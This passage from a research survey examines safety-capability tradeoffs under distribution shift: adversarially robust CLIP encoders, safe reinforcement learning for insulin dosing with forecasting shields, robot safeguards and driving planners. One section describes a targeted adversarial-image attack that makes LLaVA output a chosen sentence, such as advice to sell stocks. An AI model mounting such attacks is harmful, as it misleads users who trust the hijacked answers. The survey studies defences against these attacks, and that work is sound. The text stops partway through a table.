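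FARE makes the tradeoff flatter but doesn't make it flat. The weaker version loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and 6.1 elsewhere, so the exchange rate rises from 0.015 to 0.14. For the stronger version it rises from 0.09 to 0.26. (TeCoA's rates on the other datasets are 0.30 and 0.45.)

The losses vary widely between datasets. The stronger TeCoA model loses about 40 points on car models and on flowers, but only about 5 on CalTech's everyday objects and on sketches of ImageNet's classes. FARE at the same strength loses 14 points on cars and 21 on flowers. On satellite images, FARE's accuracy falls from 62.6 to 18.3 percent, even lower than TeCoA's, perhaps because these images look so little like the photographs in ImageNet.

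TeCoA's gain on ImageNet also depends on the training recipe. The model that Mao and colleagues released, which uses a smaller version of CLIP, loses 7.6 points on ImageNet and 13.8 on the other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it at the same strength, with more steps in each simulated attack and fewer passes through the data. The retrained model gains 8.1 points on ImageNet but still loses 11.0 on the other datasets.

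### Inside LLaVA

Many chatbots that discuss pictures use CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues put the protected encoders into one of them, LLaVA, without retraining the rest. The average clean score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 55.2 with the stronger TeCoA encoder, and to 65.0 with the FARE encoder trained at the same strength. These scores are not percentages, because captioning scores can exceed 100. Given a picture of a hospital bed and a monitor, LLaVA with TeCoA described a television in front of a blue chair. With FARE, it described a computer monitor on a table, which is closer but still leaves out the bed.

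The protection was substantial. In one test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks in response to a picture of a train. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against either of the two more strongly protected encoders.

Some of TeCoA's damage here may come from changes in embedding length, which retraining the layer between CLIP and the chatbot could correct. ImageNet accuracy does not reveal the problem. On clean ImageNet pictures, the stronger TeCoA model was slightly more accurate than the original, even though the average squared distance it had moved the embeddings was about six times FARE's (293 against 48).

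### Newer defences

Most later methods try to preserve more of the original CLIP. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PMG-AFT, which adds a penalty when the protected model's predictions drift from the original's. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) presents QT-AFT, which combines a penalty like FARE's with detailed captions.

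Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, argue that FARE's kind of penalty treats every direction of drift as equally bad, while PMG-AFT's protects only directions that separate the classes on its list. Their method, TRAG, works out how the text encoder's output moves when its input changes slightly, and penalises drift most in those directions. They compared the methods on a smaller CLIP, with training and attacks both at 2/255. Leaving ImageNet out of the averages gives:

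| Method | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, 15 others | Attacked, ImageNet | Attacked, 15 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 | 65.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 55.7 | 48.8 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2 | 53.6 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| FARE | 56.9 | 57.1 | 23.8 | 29.7 |
| QT-AFT | 55.1 | 56.1 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| TRAG | 71.2 | 58.8 | 41.5 | 34.7 |

TeCoA loses about 17 points of clean accuracy on the other datasets, while TRAG loses about 7 and is 8 points more accurate under attack. TeCoA's tradeoff in 2022 was clearly not the best available. But ImageNet is now a worse guide to performance on the other datasets. TRAG gains 9 points on ImageNet and loses 7 elsewhere, a difference of 16 points, compared with 11 for TeCoA.

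Other researchers fine-tune on captions instead of ImageNet's labels. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on a million images and their captions from the web, much like the data OpenAI first trained it on. Across 14 datasets, their full method, AdvFLYP, averaged 55.8 percent accuracy on clean images and 38.4 percent under attacks of size 1/255. TeCoA scored 51.4 and 33.0, and FARE 59.5 and 22.1. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also trains on captions, and reports about 12 points more accuracy under attack than methods trained on class labels, with clean accuracy slightly below FARE's.

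All this protection depends on the attack staying close to the strength that the developers trained for. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) attributes this limitation to adversarial fine-tuning in general. AdvFLYP's accuracy under attack falls from 38.4 percent to 21.7 when the attack doubles in size, and to 5.9 when it doubles again. The loss of clean accuracy stays at 6.2 points, so the clean accuracy lost for each point gained under attack rises from about 0.17 points to about 1.

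### Is the cost due to safety or to narrow training?

TeCoA does two things at once: it teaches CLIP to resist tampering and it teaches CLIP ImageNet's classes. The second can hide the cost of the first. A fairer unprotected baseline is CLIP fine-tuned on the same pictures without tampering. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, trained one on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

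| Clean accuracy (percent) | TinyImageNet | 16 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 57.6 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuned on clean pictures | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuned with TeCoA | 70.9 | 40.3 |

Compared with the original CLIP, TeCoA gains 13 points on TinyImageNet and loses 21 on other datasets. Compared with the fairer baseline, it loses about 6 points on TinyImageNet and 16 on other datasets. So narrow fine-tuning accounts for only about 6 of the 21 points, and training on tampered pictures still does more harm on other datasets than on TinyImageNet.

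Wang and colleagues ran the same control but found that the accuracy loss from TeCoA was no larger on other datasets. It was about 10 points on TinyImageNet and about 8 on the other 15 datasets. Clean fine-tuning raised TinyImageNet accuracy by less than 3 points in their experiment and by 19 in the later one. The training evidently went differently, and it is hard to say which result is more typical.

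Even when the loss comes from training on tampered pictures, a better training objective can avoid some of it. When Wang and colleagues added the penalty for drifting from the original CLIP's predictions, average clean accuracy rose from TeCoA's 47.0 percent to 58.3, close to the original's 60.0. Accuracy under attack also rose slightly, so most of the loss was unnecessary for the protection TeCoA gave. The effect was smaller when Xing, Wang and colleagues tried this method, PMG-AFT, on the full ImageNet, where it recovered about 3 of the 11 points that TeCoA had lost.

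They also compared a protected model trained on ImageNet with one trained on web images. The first, PMG-AFT, beat the original CLIP by 2.0 points on clean ImageNet pictures. It lost an average of 9.2 points on four collections that share many of ImageNet's classes but contain artworks, sketches, unusually hard photographs or objects at odd angles. The second, AdvFLYP, lost 7.3 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on the four collections. Without training on ImageNet, the model lost almost as many points there as on the other collections, though still a smaller share of correct answers (12 percent against 21).

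When developers fit a safeguard to the same benchmark they use to measure how much it reduces accuracy, they can miss larger losses on other data. The other datasets were not especially unfamiliar to the original CLIP, which scored 73.1 percent on the 13 in the first comparison and 74.9 percent on ImageNet. They were unfamiliar only compared with the pictures and labels used to train the safeguard. CLIP is therefore good evidence that a safeguard can reduce accuracy more outside the data used to fit it, but much weaker evidence that safeguards in general reduce capability more under distribution shift.

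A defence that involves no training shows the opposite pattern. Xing, Zhao and Sebe noticed that the embedding of a tampered picture moves unusually little when they add faint random noise. Their method checks each picture for this and, if it finds it, alters the picture to push its embedding away from where the attacker put it. Average accuracy under attack rises from 2.7 to 39.2 percent. The defence lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points on ImageNet but by an average of only 1.2 on the other 15 datasets, so here ImageNet *overstates* the cost elsewhere. (The average is flattering, because accuracy on satellite images happened to rise by 10.7 points.)

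*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) improves on this defence, raising accuracy under a stronger attack from 23.9 to 36.8 percent on five datasets, with 66.6 percent on clean images. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), which works through CLIP's prompts, reports 52.8 percent under attacks of size 1/255 and 60.0 percent on clean images, 0.4 points above the original CLIP. But the safety gains from test-time defences are less certain than these scores suggest. Xing, Zhao and Sebe assumed that the attacker knew the model but not the defence, and they note that attackers have defeated similar defences on other classifiers with attacks designed specifically for those defences.

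## Insulin dosing by reinforcement learning, on familiar and unseen patients

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, the controller of an insulin pump makes a long series of decisions, and each dose affects the patient for hours. One way to build such a controller is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step, the program observes the situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

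A program that learns only from reward may find dangerous ways to earn it. *Safe reinforcement learning* usually adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and sets a limit on it. The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the action, R the reward, C the cost and d the limit. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the expected value, so the limit applies to the average and allows an occasional disaster. If nine days in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 200, the average is 20, which satisfies a limit of 25.

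### A price on harm

*Lagrangian* methods turn the limit into a price, λ, on each unit of cost. They repeat two steps:

1. Improve the policy's score on reward minus λ times cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost. Raise λ if the cost is above d and lower it if the cost is below d, but never below zero.

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. The penalty for harm keeps rising until the policy reduces the cost to about the limit.

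Enforcing a cost limit can reduce performance a lot even in ordinary conditions. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe methods with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. PPO stayed within the limit in about 12 percent of the 24 cases. Its Lagrangian version, PPO-Lag, did so in 96 percent, but it earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two cases. Tightening PPO-Lag's limit from 25 to 15 also reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. The tradeoff therefore gets steeper as the limit gets stricter, as on Young's curve, even when conditions don't change.

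The method controls cost only in the conditions where it measures cost. Suppose a dose lowers the training patient's glucose from 150 to 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a healthy level. In a patient who is twice as sensitive to insulin, the same dose lowers it to 50, which is dangerous. The expected cost is now higher, but λ stays the same because training has ended.

### From one patient to nine others

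Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters in a diabetes simulator. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and type 2, in which the body resists insulin, the latter both with and without a pump. Every five minutes, the policy receives a glucose reading and information about recent insulin and recent and upcoming meals, and can recommend an insulin dose or some carbohydrates. It does not receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate.

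Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe algorithms for each of the three treatments and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults), which makes 72 combinations. They trained each policy on a single simulated patient, then tested it for seven simulated days on nine other patients in the same age group.

The main measure is *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. A second measure, the risk index, gives more weight to dangerous values, especially low ones. It is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 8 at both 70 and 180. At 20 mg/dL outside the range, it is 22 on the low side and 12 on the high side.

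| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Risk index, training → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

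PCPO never learned the task. The other seven algorithms all met both targets on their training patients, with more than 80 percent of time in range and a risk index below 5, but missed both on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and 10 points is about two and a half hours a day. Training on one patient is an extreme test, and training on a more varied group would probably narrow the gap.

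### The missing baseline

Safety fell under shift, but these results don't show whether the safety gain from a cost limit also fell, because all eight algorithms have a limit and Kwon and colleagues did not test an unconstrained algorithm on either group of patients. Suppose an unconstrained algorithm had kept the training patient in range 80 percent of the time, about 7 points less than CPO. On unseen patients, CPO's advantage would have disappeared if the unconstrained algorithm had scored 77 percent, but grown to about 12 points if it had scored 65 percent. The experiment also cannot show how much the limit reduces performance.

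An unconstrained algorithm might have done fairly well, because the reward in this simulator is already mostly about safety. The reward increases when the policy lowers the patient's predicted risk, and it uses the same risk formula as the cost. The simulator also has safeguards that apply to every policy. For example, it rejects insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and allows at most eight extra doses a day. The cost limit may therefore have added little, even for the training patient.

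### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to each trained policy, without retraining the policy. What the shield does depends on the current glucose level:

1. **Below 60 mg/dL**, it pushes the policy to recommend rescue carbohydrates, such as 15 grams, and blocks insulin. This rule needs no forecast.
2. **From 60 to 80**, it makes no forecasts and mostly trusts the policy. So close to the danger line, small errors in the forecast made the shield overreact and keep recommending carbohydrates that the patient did not need.
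3. **From 80 upwards**, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. It penalises any pair whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set a little under 180.

The penalty subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from an action's score before the policy converts scores into probabilities, which makes the action much less likely but still possible. Even a penalty of 5 cuts the action's odds about 150-fold. If the shield predicts no danger, it doesn't change the policy's choice. A separate rule discourages large insulin doses while glucose is between 70 and 180.

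The threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 above the clinical limit of 70, so an action with a forecast minimum of 80 keeps the patient at 70 or above if the forecast is never more than 10 too high. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast stays within that margin with probability 1 − α, an approved action is safe with at least the same probability. But the forecast may not be that accurate for many patients. On their test set, the average forecast error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, and it was above 10 in five of the nine groups.

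Even so, the shield usually helped. These are its effects on unseen patients:

| Gain in time in range (points) | CPO | PPO-Lag | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Type 2 with pump | 13.5 | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| Type 2 without pump | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 13 to 14 percent is in percentage points and applies to these two strong algorithms in patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. The shield increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment, and improved the risk index in 23. Some gains were under one point, which means little because scores for the same unshielded algorithms differ by up to about 3 points between the paper's tables. For three algorithms, the shield also made glucose more variable in patients without a pump, perhaps because rescue carbohydrates cause sudden rises. The shield did little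 for PCPO, since it mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours.

### Did safety and performance really improve together?

Time in range counts as both safety and performance here, because keeping glucose in range is the controller's job and leaving the range is the harm. A shield that improves one will automatically improve the other. To look for a tradeoff, we can treat bringing down high glucose as the job of insulin, and low glucose as the danger that insulin creates. Kwon and colleagues report how often each occurred, and they also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules, like those in some commercial pumps. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose above 250 unless enough insulin is already active. With PPO-Lag and type 1 diabetes, the results on unseen patients were:

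| Frequency (percent) | Low glucose | High glucose |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed-rule shield | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Forecasting shield | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Both shields prevented most of the low-glucose events. The fixed rules added 12.2 points of high glucose while removing 9.9 points of low glucose, or about 1.2 points added for each point removed. The forecasting shield added about 0.04 points for each point removed. The fixed rules also worsened the overall risk index in 23 of 24 combinations. The size of the tradeoff under shift therefore depends heavily on how the safeguard works.

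The forecasting shield has information that the policy lacks. Its glucose model learned from 15 days of simulated data for each age group, and it adjusts to each patient using that patient's readings. Some of the shield's benefit may come from this better knowledge of the patient, which developers could also have given to the policy directly. The CLIP experiments had a similar problem, because TeCoA taught the model ImageNet's classes while making it robust. The shield also made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower, though that may not matter much for a controller that acts every five minutes.

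For the seven algorithms that learned the task, the time-in-range results can be arranged like this (in percent, averaged over the three treatments):

| | Training patients | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| No cost limit, no shield | not reported | not reported |
| Cost limit only | 83–89 | 74–78 |
| Cost limit and shield | not reported | 79–87 |

The shield brought CPO back to about 87 percent on unseen patients, roughly its unshielded score on the training patients. Without shielded results for the training patients, we cannot tell whether the shield helps more or less on new ones. Kwon and colleagues suggest that it helps more the further conditions are from training, because the gain was larger for type 2 diabetes than for type 1. But they trained separate policies for each type, so type 2 patients were no further from their policies' training conditions than type 1 patients were from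 theirs.

In another test, Kwon and colleagues ran the policies with and without the shield, both on simulated patients who followed every recommendation the simulator allowed, as before, and on patients who followed only half. The shield still helped at the lower level of compliance, but its average gain across the eight algorithms fell from 4.9 points to 3.2. The gain for PPO-Lag hardly changed (5.6 against 5.0), while CRPO's fell from 9.2 to 2.9. This comparison probably makes the shield look somewhat better than it is, because Kwon and colleagues chose the best penalty strength separately for each level of compliance.

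### Robots under changed physics

A shield could cost more under shift if it becomes more cautious when its predictions get worse. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built one with this property. Their simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or move in circles while avoiding hazards. Gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia varied between episodes, and the shield had to infer their effects from the robot's recent movements. For each candidate action it calculates

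safety score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

where Γ is an allowance for prediction error and L says how strongly such errors can affect the safety margin. The shield raises Γ after poor predictions, so unfamiliar physics can leave fewer actions with a positive score. It picks at random from the highest-scoring safe actions or, if there are none, takes the action with the best score.

The guarantee is weaker when the shield cannot always find a safe action. If prediction errors exceed Γ with probability δ, and the shield finds no safe action with probability ε, the long-run rate of violations is at most δ + ε(1 − δ). With δ at 2 percent, the target in the experiments, the bound is 2 percent if a safe action is always available and 11.8 percent if none is available 10 percent of the time.

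In training, each physical parameter varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The shifted tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that steers the policy away from costly actions, kept violations low and rewards high across the tasks. Two other safe methods, CPO and Saute, also had few violations but earned less reward. Both had already given up reward during training, so their lower reward is not evidence that the tradeoff steepens under shift. As in the diabetes study, the main comparisons were all between safe methods, so they do not show how much reward an unconstrained robot would have earned. The added caution increased computing time per episode by 5 to 45 percent.

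A safeguard can also fail by missing danger. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a predictor that hands control to a recovery policy when an action looks unsafe or too unfamiliar to judge. They tested its warnings in two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm plugging in a USB connector. The distribution shifts included changes in appearance, added objects and different cable layouts.

| Ordinary → shifted conditions | Unsafe runs detected (percent) | False alarms on safe runs (percent) |
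|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack | 92 → 73 | 6 → 12 |
| Moving a nut onto a peg | 66 → 48 | 17 → 17 |
| Inserting a USB connector | 82 → 57 | 14 → 9 |

Under distribution shift, the predictor missed more danger in all three tasks but raised more false alarms in only one. If false alarms are what slow the robot down, the shift reduced the safety gain without consistently increasing the loss of capability. The USB robot succeeded in 83 percent of final attempts with the full system and 71 percent with the same learning method alone. The full system also reduced unsafe events during training from 56 to 15. These results do not separate ordinary from shifted conditions. The full system again had extra knowledge, because its recovery policy had learned from 200 human demonstrations of how to get out of trouble.

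### Robots that decline to act

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studied a safeguard that can stop a simulated robot arm from acting. A model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for the arm. The system adds random noise to the model's output to generate several candidate movements, then selects the best. A separate predictor estimates whether that movement would use excessive force, and the arm does not move if the estimate is above a threshold. The researchers used earlier examples to set the threshold, aiming for at most 5 percent of executed movements to be unsafe.

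In ordinary conditions, abstention cut unsafe movements from 8.6 percent to 2.7 percent. Reported task success rose from 68 to 70 percent, but this figure presumably counts only the robot's attempts, since it cannot complete a task it declines. If so, the robot attempted 78 percent of tasks and completed about 55 percent of all tasks (0.78 × 0.70), 13 points lower than without abstention.

| With abstention (percent) | Unsafe movements | Abstentions | Task success |
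|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 2.7 | 22 | 70 |
| Harder version of the tasks | 4.1 | 29 | 62 |
| New objects | 3.8 | 31 | 61 |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4 | 28 | 66 |
| More noise in the candidates | 8.7 | 16 | 59 |

Task success fell in all four shifts, but Singh and colleagues report success without abstention only for ordinary conditions, so the drops cannot be attributed to the safeguard. In the first three shifts, the robot abstained more often and the typical rate of unsafe movements stayed below 5 percent, which is consistent with a safeguard that gives up some capability to preserve safety.

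Results differed in the fourth shift. Singh and colleagues had set the threshold using noise levels up to 0.20, and at 0.25 the rate of unsafe movements was about three times as high as in ordinary conditions, while the robot abstained less often. They recommend calibrating on a wider range of noise than the robot will use, which works for a setting that developers control but is harder to do for unfamiliar tasks. When they left three difficult tasks out of the predictor's training, the rate of unsafe movements exceeded 5 percent on all three, ranging from 5.2 percent for picking up tomato sauce to 9.4 percent for ketchup.

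## Simulated driving planners in ordinary and rare traffic scenes

A self-driving car can usually reduce its immediate risk by slowing down, so driving safeguards typically reduce capability by making the car wait when it could safely go. A component called the *planner* decides whether to wait or go. Several times a second, it takes in a map, a route and the positions of nearby road users, and produces a new *trajectory*, which sets the car's path and speed for the next few seconds.

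### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described a safety rule that barely hinders a robot in a sparse crowd but stops it in a dense one. The robot predicts where each pedestrian will go, adds a margin for error, and rules out every path that crosses one of the predicted areas. Suppose the robot is in a corridor 6 metres wide and has to leave 1.5 metres for each person. Two people walking side by side take up 3 metres, so the robot can pass. Four people take up all 6, so it stops.

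Better predictions allow smaller margins, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk. People get through crowds by making room for each other, and a planner that predicts each person separately does not account for this. Trautman's planner predicts how the robot and the people will move together. He tested it in a 488-run study in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At close to one person per square metre, it did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation model was more cautious but behaved unsafely more than three times as often, partly because a robot that finds no clear path may make sudden detours. One robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

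In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) varied the density of a simulated crowd in a 3-by-3-metre area. They tested ORCA, a classic method that calculates which speeds and directions avoid a collision, and several planners trained by reinforcement learning among 11 to 16 pedestrians. One learned planner received a penalty only for collisions. Two others also received a penalty for entering people's personal space, and for one of them that penalty weakened as the crowd got denser.

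| Reached the goal without a collision (percent) | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| Learned, collision penalty only | 95.8 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 79.6 |
| Learned, fixed personal-space penalty | 97.8 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 80.4 |
| Learned, weakening personal-space penalty | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 86.4 |

ORCA's success rate fell by 20 points, and it spent more time standing still. But the planner with only a collision penalty fell by 16 points, so much of ORCA's decline may be due to the crowd rather than its caution. The weakening penalty changed success by less than a point with 11 and 15 people and raised it by almost 7 points with 21, where the fixed penalty raised it by less than a point. The weakening penalty helped most under distribution shift, though this result is uncertain because the baseline's success rate with 21 people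 varied by about 7 points between training runs.

### How a driving simulator keeps score

Most of the driving results below come from nuPlan, a collection of about 1,500 hours of recorded human driving with a simulator. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives a simulated car through a recorded scene, and each decision affects what it faces next. In reactive mode the other cars respond to it, and in non-reactive mode they repeat what they did in the recording. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has roughly this form:

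score = (0 after a serious failure, otherwise 1) × weighted average of progress, safe distance, speed-limit compliance and comfort

Serious failures include causing a collision, leaving the road and standing still for too long. Like time in range in the diabetes study, the score mixes safety with capability. It also contains a value judgment, because a car that stops for good gets the same zero as one that hits a pedestrian. (A stopped car can cause trouble too, as robotaxis did in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.)

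Ordinary nuPlan scenes seldom require more than staying in lane. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) therefore built interPlan by adding obstacles, pedestrians or new destinations to recorded scenes. interPlan has ten scenes of each of eight types. A planner gets credit for completing the lane changes its route requires and scores zero if it gets stuck behind an obstacle.

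### A cautious planner on four benchmarks

PDM-Closed is a planner made of hand-written rules. It follows the centre of its lane, cannot change lanes, and uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It simulates several candidate trajectories, with different speeds and small sideways offsets, and picks the best. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that PDM-Closed scored 92–93 on ordinary scenes, compared with 76–77 for IDM alone. A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which had 25 teams.

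Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, compared it with other planners on two ordinary sets of scenes (Val14 and Test14-Random), a hard set (Test14-Hard) and interPlan. Diffusion-ES, the boldest of these, generates many possible trajectories with a model trained on human driving, then improves them by trial and error. SAH-Drive switches between PDM-Closed and a similar trajectory generator. In reactive mode, the scores were:

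| Planner | Val14 | Test14-Random | Test14-Hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 74 | 62 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 91 | 75 | 42 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 77 | 80 | 61 | 33 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83 | 83 | 69 | 24 |
| Diffusion-ES (learned) | 92 | not reported | 77 | 57 |
| SAH-Drive (hybrid) | 90 | 87 | 83 | 64 |

PDM-Closed and Diffusion-ES tie on the ordinary scenes of Val14, but Diffusion-ES is 15 points ahead on the rare scenes of interPlan. The Val14 scores alone show no drawback to PDM-Closed's caution. The comparison is loose, though, because it is between two different planners rather than one planner with and without caution. Diffusion-ES is also too slow for a real car, taking about 5 seconds to plan a trajectory, compared with 0.1 seconds for PDM-Closed.

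Rare scenes are also hard for less cautious planners. Diffusion Planner has no rule that keeps it in its lane, yet its score falls by 59 points between Val14 and interPlan, more than PDM-Closed's 50. In *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adds hazards to real driving images, seven planners steered into the danger area in 78 to 92 percent of cases. PDM-Closed's 50-point drop is therefore weak evidence of how much its caution hurts its performance.

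Test14-Hard is also unfair to PDM-Closed, because any planner would look weak on scenes chosen for its own poor results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *CAFE-AD* (2025) that the test's creators ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it did worst.

### Where caution costs progress and where it pays

The interPlan average hides large differences between scene types:

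| Scene type | IDM | PDM-Closed | Diffusion-ES | SAH-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 0 | 18 | 71 | 72 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 51 | 44 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 0 | 9 | 52 | 78 |
| Edging around a parked car | 0 | 74 | 88 | 80 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 61 | 62 | 61 | 64 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 62 | 58 | 63 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 61 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
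| Jaywalkers | 66 | 48 | 13 | 47 |

Caution lowers a planner's score most when something blocks the lane. At an accident site, PDM-Closed stops behind the crashed cars and stays there. Overtaking requires driving into the oncoming lane, and PDM-Closed managed it only in the easiest of the ten scenes, where no traffic was coming. Diffusion-ES scores 43 to 53 points higher than PDM-Closed in construction zones, at accident sites and in overtaking.

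PDM-Closed leads Diffusion-ES by 35 points in scenes with jaywalkers, because Diffusion-ES hits pedestrians who step out suddenly. Fan and colleagues conclude that a planner needs to drive cautiously around jaywalkers but boldly when overtaking.

The evidence is much stronger for overtaking than for jaywalkers. Fan and colleagues tested the rule-based and learned halves of SAH-Drive separately. On overtaking, the rule-based half scored 9 and the learned half 74. But on jaywalkers the rule-based half scored 29 and the learned half 44, the reverse of what their conclusion implies. A single scene can also change a jaywalker score by as much as 10 points. Hallgarten and colleagues found that PDM-Closed itself was not always cautious enough, and that the simpler IDM did better. PDM-Closed looks only 2 seconds ahead when choosing its speed, which was too short to avoid a collision in two scenes,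 and in another it swerved past pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting.

Whether caution raises a planner's average score therefore depends on the mix of scenes. In a test with only overtaking and jaywalker scenes, PDM-Closed would beat Diffusion-ES if jaywalker scenes made up more than 55 percent of the total (43/78). InterPlan has many blocked lanes and few pedestrians. A newer variant in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) has 80 scenes that all involve jaywalkers or giving way, so it would probably favour cautious planners.

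### What happens when a planner may change lanes

The lane-change scores look almost equal because a planner that stays in the wrong lane still gets points for safety and comfort. Separate figures for reaching the right lane and avoiding collisions show the tradeoff better. Hallgarten and colleagues also tested two planners with and without the ability to change lanes. They added this ability to IDM using MOBIL, a rule for deciding when a lane change is safe, and to PDM-Closed using Llama-7B, a language model that chose between actions such as merging, overtaking and waiting.

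| Lane-change scenes (percent) | Reached the right lane | Avoided collisions |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0 | 100 |
| IDM with MOBIL | 52 | 80 |
| PDM-Closed | 0 | 100 |
| PDM-Closed with Llama-7B | 43 | 87 |

These planners stay in lane because they lack the skill to change lanes, but a rule against lane changes, added as a safeguard, would have the same effect. For IDM with MOBIL, such a rule would keep the car from reaching the right lane in 52 percent of scenes and prevent collisions in 20 percent, an exchange rate of 2.6. On Val14, IDM scored 77 without lane changes and 75 with them, so the rule would not appear to lower the score in ordinary traffic. This fits the hypothesis well and is explained by how rarely ordinary scenes require a lane change.

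How much safety a planner loses by driving more boldly also depends on how well it changes lanes. Some of MOBIL's collisions happened because the steering swung from side to side, and others because it wrongly expected cars behind to brake. Adding Llama-7B to PDM-Closed raised its interPlan score from 42 to 53, while its jaywalker score stayed at 48, so the bolder driving did no measurable harm in the jaywalker scenes.

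Simulators may make bold driving look safer than it is. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that simulated traffic often gives way, so a planner that accelerates when it should yield may still avoid a collision. They compared planned trajectories with those of human drivers in 151 difficult real scenes. One leading planner introduced an additional danger in 65 percent of the scenes, and another did so in 51 percent.

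### Hesitation from rules and hesitation from data

A planner that learns by imitating recorded driving can also learn to hesitate or stand still. According to *CAFE-AD*, about 45 percent of the recorded scenes in nuPlan are static, such as waiting in traffic. PLUTO, a planner trained by imitating these recordings, stayed still in some scenes where the human driver had moved off.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the training to counter this. Their method mixes features from other types of scene into the most common ones, and also removes information that matters little to the car's decision. They tested PLUTO and their own planner on Test14-Hard, each with and without a rule-based step after the neural network:

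| Score on Test14-Hard | No collision at fault | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO, network only | 87.7 | 64.9 | 86.0 |
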